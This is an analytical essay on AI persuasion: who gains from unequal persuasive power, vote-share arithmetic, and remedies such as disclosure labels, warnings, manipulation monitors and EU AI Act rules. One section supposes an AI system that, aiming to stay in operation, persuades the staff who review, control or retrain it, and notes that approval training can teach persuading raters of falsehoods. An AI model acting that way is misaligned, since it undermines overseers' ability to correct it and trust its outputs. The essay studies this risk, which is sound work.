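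## Who gains from unequal persuasive power

Kokotajlo expected movements with better persuasion tools to grow at their rivals' expense. A more general version of this worry is that AI will concentrate influence in a few hands. The argument has four steps:

1. Persuasion decides some important contests.
2. AI systems persuade better than the people who now do it for a living.
3. Some people and organisations have better access to these systems than others, or more control over them.
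4. So influence over those contests will pass to whoever has the access or the control.

Unequal persuasive power could benefit the organisations that buy AI systems, the companies that supply them, or the systems themselves if they had aims of their own.

### Contests that persuasion decides

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* gives legislation, investment, fundraising and close elections as examples of where people can gain from persuasion. Fundraising is the clearest case, because a charity that persuades donors gets their money. Elections are less clear. Kalla and Broockman's best guess was that campaigning persuades about one voter in 800, which is enough to matter only when the result is very close. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about six million. A campaign that persuaded one in 800 of those voters would have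 persuaded about 7,500 people.

Many decisions also depend on something other than persuasion. An owner with 60% of a company's shares does not have to convince the other shareholders, and a minister who agrees with a lobbyist may lack the money to act. Persuasion matters most when the people deciding are unsure and free to choose, as when a planning committee is split four to four and its ninth member is undecided. The concentration argument applies only to such contests.

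The second premise is well supported for typed conversations between strangers. In these conversations, AI systems beat professional canvassers and elite debaters by enough that an organisation could use them to replace its persuaders as well as to assist them. The saving could be large, since a 14-minute conversation costs about £33 in wages at the £140 an hour that the researchers paid the canvassers. But clients also pay many professional persuaders for their access and knowledge. A lobbyist earns part of his fee because officials return his calls and he knows which committee will make the decision. If a client replaced him with a chatbot, the letters would be better argued, but fewer officials might read them.

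### Buyers

The most persuasive systems are so far neither scarce nor very expensive. If they were, rich organisations would have a clear advantage. The systems that beat the experts were commercial models that a small charity could also have rented. The Levers experiments also made a model that can run on a laptop roughly as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

However, that improvement required data from more than 56,000 conversations, including how far each listener's opinion moved. Few small organisations have such data. The researchers who ran the expert contest published only 24 example transcripts, partly because transcripts with these measurements could help someone train a persuasion model. A large campaign could collect its own data by surveying the people its chatbot talks to.

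The bigger advantage of wealth is that it buys an audience. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* points out that most studies of digital persuasion leave this out. Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter. At that rate, a campaign with $10 million could persuade between 135,000 and 208,000 people, while a residents' group with $10,000 could persuade between 135 and 208. The campaign's figures are optimistic, because Chen and colleagues found chatbots much harder to scale up than conventional campaigning. Rich buyers could reach more people long before AI, but a more persuasive system makes each contact they pay for more likely to persuade.

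### Suppliers

The companies that build the systems could gain even if every buyer had equal access, because they decide which positions their models will argue for and how well. Suppose both campaigns in a referendum rent the same model, which moves listeners 13 points toward Yes when the Yes campaign uses it but only 9 points toward No when the No campaign does. If the effects simply add up, a voter who talks to both campaigns ends up 4 points closer to Yes. The No campaign cannot correct this by matching its opponent's spending.

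Users can see when an AI system refuses to argue for a position, as when GPT-5.2 mostly declined to promote conspiracy theories, but a campaign that receives slightly weaker arguments than its opponent may never find out. If it does, it can switch to another supplier, and competition between persuaders can protect listeners as long as the persuaders do not all favor the same side. However, AI companies share some interests. A law that made them liable for harm done by their systems would cost all of them money, so each would have a reason to weaken the arguments its system gives for that law.

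Suppliers also reach the public directly through their chatbots, without paying for attention. One hidden instruction, like the guideline that appears to have slanted Grok's explanations of posts about abortion, could affect all of a chatbot's users at once. The effect might still be small, since Kalla found that eight weeks of stealth persuasion on one policy barely changed opinions. A supplier could also lose many customers if a hidden slant were exposed.

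In the June 2026 newsletter *Import AI 462*, Jack Clark concludes that if AI can out-persuade people, "those who control AI can change society". Clark co-founded Anthropic, so his own company may have this power. He thinks societies have to decide who should get these capabilities. If the market alone decides, advertising may become far more effective, with harmful side effects. If only governments have them, an authoritarian regime could use them to stay in power.

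AI suppliers cannot stay neutral about who gains from their models' persuasive power. McKenna imagines health officials who need more than 95% of people to accept a new vaccine and use chatbots to persuade hesitant parents. People who believe the vaccine does more good than harm will probably approve, while those who believe the opposite will see an abuse of power. Allowing models to argue only for true conclusions would not settle the dispute, because the two groups disagree about what is true. A supplier that lets its models argue for anything avoids judging the vaccine but gives an advantage to the side that can pay for more conversations.

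### AI systems with aims of their own

An AI system might also gain influence for itself. If it had an aim that its developers did not intend, such as staying in operation, it might advance that aim by persuading just a few of the staff who review its work, control its access or decide when to retrain it.

Training on raters' approval could help an AI system persuade people of false claims, because a developer can easily ask raters whether an explanation convinced them but needs an expert to find out whether it was correct. Staff may also come to trust a system because its advice is good on matters they can check, and then rely on it for matters they can't.

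It is uncertain how serious this danger is. People tend to be wary of strangers who want something from them, and one short conversation seldom leads anyone to act against their own interests. Researchers also disagree about whether AI systems will have lasting aims of their own. A system that had such aims and could plan over months might have more effective ways of gaining power than persuasion. But if it did gain power, both its buyers and its supplier would lose influence.

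### Dominating a society's arguments

McKenna fears that a few powerful actors could dominate what he calls the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments that a society uses to discuss moral and political questions. His argument does not depend on the second premise, that AI systems persuade better than professionals. When he wrote, the evidence suggested that AI and people were about equally persuasive, and he thinks people's wariness may limit how persuasive any system can become.

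Nobody can think of every argument alone, so people rely on newspapers, think tanks and universities for them. Ideally, these institutions supply a representative sample, with the main arguments on every side and a proportionate number of weaker ones. McKenna thinks AI could distort the sample because it produces arguments in minutes that would take people far longer, and the quantity can make up for lower quality. Only a few companies can afford to build the leading systems, so they could determine the balance of arguments on any subject, even if they had good intentions and promoted only what they believed.

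McKenna deliberately considers a favourable case, in which the persuader offers genuine reasons for a conclusion he wants people to accept. Domination is less obviously wrong in that case. In logic, a sound argument has true premises and a conclusion that follows from them. If every argument people heard were sound, every conclusion would be true, and nobody would be misled about any of them.

Most public questions require people to weigh good arguments on both sides. Suppose there are ten good arguments for building a bypass around a town, such as quieter streets and fewer accidents, and ten against it, such as the cost and the loss of a wood. A construction firm's chatbots spread all ten arguments in favour, while residents hear only two of those against. Everything they hear may be true, but the case for the bypass will seem much stronger than it is. A resident who knows who paid for the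 chatbots can discount what they write, but she still won't know the other eight arguments against it.

People can object to domination even if the dominant side is right. John Stuart Mill argued that people who cannot answer the other side's reasons have no grounds for preferring their own opinion. If the town's residents can no longer explain the case against the bypass, they won't notice when falling traffic makes that case stronger. McKenna is unsure about the broader worry that reliance on AI will leave society unable to understand important issues. He sees no clear reason why people would stop making and examining arguments themselves.

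Another objection is to the power itself. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone has unchecked power over them, even if that person never uses it badly, just as a slave with a kind master is still a slave. By this standard, a company that could decide which arguments a society hears has too much power, however well it chooses. The objection is weaker if people can easily get arguments elsewhere, because that limits the company's power.

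McKenna compares AI persuaders to the Sophists, ancient Greek teachers who sold skill in argument and would help a client argue for any conclusion. He means this as a criticism, but a resident can use the same flexibility to ask for the case against a proposed bypass, and may get a fuller answer than her local newspaper would give. Mass-produced arguments can also only persuade people who read them, so McKenna's worry seems to apply most to companies whose chatbots people already consult.

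### Cheap advocacy for outsiders

Persuasive AI could also spread influence more widely. The researchers who ran the expert contest suggest it could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. An earlier version of their paper, which Clark quotes, also mentions public defenders and people who represent themselves in court.

The contest's results support this hope as far as skill is concerned. A charity whose volunteers argue about as well as the randomly recruited laypeople would gain 8.2 points per conversation by switching to AI. A rival that already employs people as good as the elite debaters would gain only 4.6, so it would lose its 3.6-point lead once both had switched.

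This kind of levelling is most likely where the audience has to listen. A judge must consider both sides' submissions, so a tenant without a lawyer can benefit a great deal from using AI to argue her case well. Her landlord can use AI too, but a limit on the length of submissions keeps him from burying her argument under hundreds of pages. In an election, voters don't have to read what a small party sends them, so even a party with better arguments still needs money to reach them.

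AI might also help groups with few professional writers among their supporters. If such a group had hardly any public voice before, it can use a chatbot to make arguments that other people had not heard. The benefit is less certain in fundraising. The experiment in which Claude raised more money for Save the Children than the canvassers did not measure whether donors later gave less to other charities. If they did, AI fundraising would partly move money from one good cause to another.

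### Equal skill and unequal volume

If both sides in a contest have good persuaders, their efforts may cancel out. This depends on how many people hear each side. Suppose a town with 100,000 voters holds a referendum, and both campaigns use the same chatbot. For every 100 voters it talks to, a campaign gains two who would otherwise have voted the other way. The Yes campaign talks to 60,000 voters and the No campaign to 20,000, so the net gain for Yes is

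0.02 × 60,000 − 0.02 × 20,000 = 800 votes

If 49,000 people originally intended to vote Yes, the net gain of 800 brings Yes to 49,800 votes, and it still loses. If both campaigns then get a better chatbot, which wins over four voters in every 100, the net gain doubles to 1,600 and Yes wins with 50,600 votes. The campaigns are still equally skilled, but the improvement helps Yes more because its campaign talks to more people.

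The two campaigns' efforts cancel out only among voters who hear both. If Yes reaches 60% of the town and No reaches 20%, and each picks voters at random, 12% of the town hears both, 48% hears only Yes and 8% hears only No.

Cheaper conversations do not necessarily help the smaller side. Suppose one campaign has £330,000 and the other £33,000. Suppose also that each persuades four in every 100 voters it talks to, and that a second conversation with the same voter has no further effect.

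| Cost per conversation | Voters the richer campaign reaches | Voters the poorer campaign reaches | Net gain for the richer campaign, in votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| £33 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 360 |
| £3.30 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 3,600 |
| £1 | 100,000 | 33,000 | 2,680 |
| £0.33 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 |

At first, falling costs favour the richer campaign, because one with ten times the budget can buy ten times as many conversations. Once the richer campaign has talked to everyone, further falls in cost help only the poorer one. Costs may not fall that far, because AI-written text is already cheap but getting people's attention is still expensive. If only a small share of voters will ever talk to a campaign's chatbot, as the low response rates so far suggest, both sides may be able to reach all of those voters. Their efforts would then cancel out sooner, but few votes would be at stake.

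Opposing campaigns also can't cancel each other out when only one side has a persuader. A tax break worth millions to one company may cost each household only a few pence, so the company has good reason to pay for advocacy but no household does. When both sides do campaign but each mainly reaches its own supporters, the average opinion may stay the same while the two groups move further apart.

Even if two campaigns cancel each other out completely, neither can safely stop, because the other would then gain votes. In the last row of the table, each spends £33,000 without changing the result. Voters may be better informed if what they heard from both sides was accurate, but the money goes to the companies that sell the chatbots and advertising.

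## Ways to narrow the gap or limit its harm

Neither of those campaigns can stop alone without losing ground to the other, but listeners, developers and lawmakers can all reduce the harm from their contest. Listeners can find out what a persuader wants, or use an AI system that works for them. Developers and governments can restrict what a persuasive system may do. Most of these remedies may weaken honest arguments as well as misleading ones.

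### Labels that say who wrote a message

The simplest proposal is to tell people when AI has written something. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,601 Americans. Each read an AI-written message about a policy few people have firm views on, such as importing medicines or paying college athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some were told that a human policy expert did, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

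The messages moved support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100, regardless of the label. The estimated difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points (95% interval −1.7 to 2.0), so the label could have removed at most about a fifth of the effect. Of the people who saw a label, 92% accepted it, so widespread disbelief does not explain the small difference. However, the researchers had corrected the messages' factual errors and described the model as an "expert" in the label, which may have offset any distrust.

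Labels do more for pictures than for text. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans social media posts containing misleading AI-made images. In the first of two experiments, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief in a post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations, and the label "manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. A statistic about drug prices can be correct whether a person or an AI wrote it, but a photograph is evidence of an event only if a camera recorded it, so learning that software made the picture removes the reason to believe it.

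Even an effective label can make people doubt true information. Wittenberg and colleagues cite research in which people judged news headlines, including true ones, to be less accurate when those headlines were labeled as written by AI.

### Disclosing what the persuader wants

A fuller disclosure would state the persuader's aim as well as the fact that the content is AI-generated. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared these two kinds of disclosure. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it using facts and evidence and had been told to hide its goal. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a card and a banner saying that the content was AI-generated. A third group's card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its purpose.

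Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no disclosure, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the full disclosure. People learned almost nothing new from the AI label. In every group, 98% or 99% knew they had talked to an AI chatbot, and nearly 30% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one.

A listener who knows a speaker's aim can better judge how the speaker chose what to say. If an encyclopedia gives her ten facts in favour of a tax, she can treat them as a fair sample. If the speaker would have left out anything against the tax, the same ten facts are much weaker evidence, even though they are all true. She can't tell which kind of sample she has from the author's name, whether the author is a human or a machine.

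That explanation may be incomplete, because everyone in the experiment had heard that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy. The third group learned the chatbot's exact instructions, which included an order to conceal its goal, and that order may have put people off more than the goal did. The experiment cannot separate the two effects. An advocate that argues openly has no such order to reveal, so disclosure might reduce its persuasiveness less.

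Campaigns have little reason to volunteer this information, because people who saw the full disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties against it. A deployer could also publish a false account of its instructions, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

### General warnings

Warning people about AI persuasion does not require the persuader's cooperation. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short warning that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate and that the models may stress one side of an issue. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot instructed to change their views, and some of them saw the warning first.

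The warnings cut the change in people's views by 48% (interval 37% to 60%), or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. In the second experiment, also telling some people which way the chatbot would argue made no detectable difference. Perhaps people mainly needed reminding that a chatbot can have an agenda. People's general trust in AI did not fall significantly. The research had not yet gone through peer review, and the warnings might work less well once people had seen them many times.

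Disclosure had much less effect in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 regular readers choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. When a chatbot promoted the sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one. When the researchers also warned people and marked the promoted books "Sponsored", 55.5% still did, a difference that could be due to chance. If people had picked at random, about 20% would have chosen a sponsored book, so the warning and labels removed only about a seventh of the chatbot's influence.

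Voters who read that a chatbot is intended to change their political views have a clearer reason to resist than shoppers, who had asked for a recommendation and may still find that a sponsored book is a good one. The shoppers may also have failed to connect the labels with the advice, since even with the labels, people correctly identified the promoted books only about a third of the time.

### Whether warnings weaken accurate arguments

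Halving a chatbot's influence helps only if the chatbot would have misled people. Suppose ten chatbots each move their listeners by 10 points, seven of them towards the truth and three away from it. A warning that halves every effect cuts the net movement towards the truth from 40 points to 20, which is a net harm. If seven of the ten were misleading, the same warning would halve the damage. A warning is useful in both situations only if it weakens misleading arguments more than accurate ones.

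Orchinik and Rand did not test that, but Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) provide some evidence in *Just the Facts*, which repeated their earlier experiment on debunking conspiracy theories while changing one feature at a time. Belief in a theory fell by 10.9 points when a model argued against it as before, and by 9.1 points when people also learned beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. The difference could be due to chance, and the researchers estimated at least a 97% probability that at least half of the effect remained with disclosure.

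Disclosure therefore seems to have reduced the debunking chatbot's persuasive effect less than it reduced that of the campaign chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. But the two studies used different models, subjects and wording, and *Just the Facts* could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points. Researchers could test this directly by giving participants the same warning before accurate and misleading conversations about the same claim.

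### Shorter and slower replies

A regulator could also weaken AI persuaders by limiting the speed and length of their replies, which explain most of AI's lead over human experts. But people would then get less information, because the slowed systems in the expert contest made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. A voter asking about a tax would get far fewer answers about what it would cost, who would pay it and what other countries had tried.

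A milder limit, on how much a chatbot can say, would interfere less with useful persuasion but probably give less protection too. When another version of the *Just the Facts* experiment required the model to be brief, it wrote half as many words and made 18 claims instead of 26, but its debunking was not detectably weaker. The expert contest implies that each doubling of claims adds about 2.6 points. At that rate, the cut would weaken the effect by only about 1.5 points, too little for the experiment to detect. A second experiment replaced the conversation with one tailored message, which kept an estimated 79% of the effect (interval 58% to 101%). Restricting chatbots to a single reply would therefore do little harm to a useful correction, and if misleading messages work in the same way, it would offer little protection from them.

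Limits on length also don't reduce the number of people a chatbot can reach, so a slowed chatbot that argues as well as an elite debater could still talk to a million people. Lawmakers would have to decide which systems to slow, because a limit on every chatbot would hamper a patient who asks how her six medicines interact. If the limit covered only attempts to persuade, someone would have to identify them, and telling the user about them may then be simpler than slowing the chatbot.

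For purchases, giving people time to reconsider afterwards may work better than slowing the conversation. European Union law already lets consumers cancel most online and doorstep purchases within 14 days. A buyer can use those days to check what a chatbot told her, without losing any information. Voters can't withdraw a vote, but a campaign chatbot could at least give them a copy of the conversation, including its sources.

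### Refusing to argue for falsehoods

Developers can also restrict what a model will argue for. This can leave honest persuasion largely intact, as Costello and colleagues found when they told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments about conspiracy theories. Refusing altogether, as GPT-5.2 mostly did, blocks more legitimate uses. A teacher preparing a lesson on propaganda may need a convincing example, and a mother may want to know what her son finds persuasive about a conspiracy theory before she talks to him.

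Refusals can also suppress a claim that turns out to be true, as with the CIA's drug experiments. A model could instead present the case for a disputed claim and include corrections where the evidence contradicts it. The teacher and the mother would still get what they needed, while a campaign trying to mislead people would have to remove the corrections. Neither policy would help much in ordinary politics, where people usually disagree about how to weigh true considerations.

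### An AI system on the listener's side

A person cannot check 37 claims in 15 minutes, but another AI system might be able to. Researchers have begun to test software that reads a user's conversation with a chatbot and warns the user about manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes an experiment in which 488 people asked a chatbot for advice and it secretly steered them towards something harmful, such as taking high risks with their money. The chatbot moved beliefs by 15.3 points among people without help, and by 3.3 points among people whose screens highlighted each manipulative phrase and named the hidden motive.

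However, the tool's highlights relied on access to the chatbot's own plan for each reply, which an outside tool would not normally have. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies for manipulation from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels matched theirs little better than chance. The tool also began with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. A general warning alone halved persuasion in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, so the highlights may account for only part of the benefit.

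*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026) tested a monitor that checked for manipulation using only the conversation. The 150 participants planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that followed a script of ten manipulative replies, one of which promoted an expensive hotel with poor ratings. In one group, a cartoon dog barked when the monitor detected possible manipulation, and people could dismiss the warning. This group followed 53.7% of the chatbot's slanted recommendations, compared with 71.7% in the group without a monitor. When people had to type a response to each warning before continuing, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from the group without a monitor.

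These estimates are rough because each group had only 30 people. The warnings also did not make people better at recognising manipulation. Across the whole study, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message, although they had a button for it. The barking may just have made people more cautious. The experiment counted only manipulative recommendations, so it cannot show whether the dog would also have put people off good advice.

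False alarms make that a real concern. In the group with dismissible warnings, the monitor caught about nine of the ten scripted manipulations but also flagged about four other replies, so nearly a third of its warnings were probably mistaken. An honest adviser who gives detailed answers would trigger more false alarms than one who says little. If a fact-checking tool wrongly disputed one true claim in 20, it would dispute about two claims in an honest conversation containing 37.

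A full adviser would narrow the gap without silencing anyone by finding the other side of the argument for the listener, which a tool that only warns leaves her to do herself. For example, the adviser could show the tenant which rents her landlord left out.

The tenant would then depend on the adviser instead. Poonsiriwong and colleagues write that a monitor is structurally "a second layer of persuasion", because it changes how people read another system's words. It also has to read everything the user writes, and could learn which users are easiest to steer. The researchers recommend running the monitor on the user's own device and having independent auditors examine it. Even if an adviser is honest, millions of people using it would all share its mistakes, as in the town with one chatbot. And if the same company supplies both the persuader and the adviser, the second opinion may not be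 independent.

People who most need an adviser may not get one. In the Watchdog experiment, participants who trusted AI more followed more of the slanted recommendations and reported noticing less manipulation, though the researchers measured trust only afterwards. People who see no danger have no reason to install a tool against it, which is an argument for building protection into phones and browsers.

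### The European ban on manipulative AI

The law can protect people who take no precautions. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if two conditions are met. First, the technique must have the aim or effect of appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have. Second, that decision must cause significant harm to somebody, or be reasonably likely to.

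The Act's preamble gives serious damage to health or finances as the main examples of significant harm, and it includes harm that builds up over time. It also says that ordinary, lawful advertising is not manipulative in itself. These conditions keep regulators from prosecuting everyone who sells with a chatbot, but they also exclude most of what might change a society's beliefs. A voter who switches parties after a misleading conversation has made a decision she would not otherwise have made, but it would be hard to show that the decision significantly harmed her or anyone else.

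The word "purposefully" in the ban seemed to exempt systems that learn to manipulate without anyone intending it. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the ban can also cover manipulation that a system learned in training. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which will ultimately decide what the ban covers.

A ban on techniques also doesn't address the main source of AI's persuasive power. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues found that a model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 10.9 points when it could use facts, but by only 3.8 points when told to argue without evidence or reasoning. Banning persuasion with facts would be absurd, so a system that argues only from selected true facts could comply with the ban and keep most of its advantage.

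### Disclosure rules for political chatbots

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the same Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's evidence suggests that disclosure will hardly change how persuasive political chatbots are. Disclosure is still useful because people may want to know whether they are confiding in a person.

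The European regulation on political advertising comes closer to what worked in their experiment. It requires advertisements to name their sponsor and, if they use personal data to choose an audience, to explain how. But as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out, it does not govern AI chatbots. The AI Act classes as high-risk any system intended to influence how people vote, though the duties for such systems have not yet taken effect.

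Most American states do not require campaigns to disclose that a chatbot is an AI system. Since 2019, California has prohibited people from using a bot to deceive someone online about its artificial identity in order to influence a vote. The law refers to websites and apps, so it may not cover text messages. In a demonstration of Convos.ai's software for CBS News, the chatbot introduced itself as "an Agent from the Trump 2024 team" and called itself a digital assistant only when asked. Its greeting did not mention that the system would give the voter a score.

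### How AI companies treat persuasion

Regulators can also act before anyone deploys a model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers of the most capable models show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. It lists harmful manipulation among four risks that they must assess and reduce, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Harmful manipulation here means the risk that a model could strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. This covers a minister being lobbied as well as the electorate, and it does not require an identifiable victim. But signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign when the code came out. Companies that sign largely set their own thresholds for acceptable risk.

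Google DeepMind and OpenAI have moved in opposite directions. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets the capability levels at which a model needs extra safeguards. A model reaches the manipulation level if people could misuse it to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this would likely cause severe harm. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues are one way to measure this capability.

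OpenAI's Preparedness Framework originally tracked persuasion as a risk, and in 2024 the company rated GPT-4o "medium" for it. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025, when it limited the framework to severe harms that it could measure and that would be either immediate or irreversible. A gradual change in public opinion does not fit that description well. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its rules against political campaigning and lobbying, its investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave.

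The evidence that reach matters more than persuasiveness gives some support to OpenAI's approach, since testing a model's ability doesn't show how many people it will reach. But a company can enforce its rules only on its own systems, so a campaign can avoid them by using an open model. Google DeepMind's threshold covers a model's ability wherever customers use it, but the threshold is so high that a model could slightly shift the beliefs of millions of people without meeting it.

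The table applies the rules to the four cases from the section on definitions.

| Rule | Declared advocate | Forty claims | Approval-trained system | Flattering companion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, ban on manipulation | Missed, with an open aim and no clear harm | Probably missed if the claims are true | Covered only if he suffers significant harm, such as losing his savings | Missed, since she is better off |
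| AI Act, disclosure of AI | Satisfied if the user knows it is an AI | The same | The same | The same |
| EU code of practice | Covered only if it could distort beliefs on a large scale | The same | Doubtful, since nobody planned it | Probably missed |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Missed unless the harm is severe | The same | The same | The same |
| OpenAI's rules and Model Spec | Forbidden as political campaigning | Forbidden if political | Contrary to the Model Spec, which rejects flattery | Contrary to the Model Spec |

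OpenAI's rules cover the most cases on paper, but users and regulators have little means of checking whether the company follows them. This matters most when the company supplying the chatbot is itself the persuader. A slight slant in a popular chatbot's answers would probably escape every rule in the table, because no campaign asked for it and no single user suffers much. Outsiders can look for such a slant if they know the chatbot's instructions. Tsirtsis and colleagues could test which guideline tilted Grok's explanations of posts about abortion because X had published its guidelines. A law could require other companies to publish theirs and let auditors confirm that the published instructions are the ones in use. Slants that come from training would not appear in any instructions, so auditors would have to find them by asking several companies' systems the same questions and comparing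 the answers.
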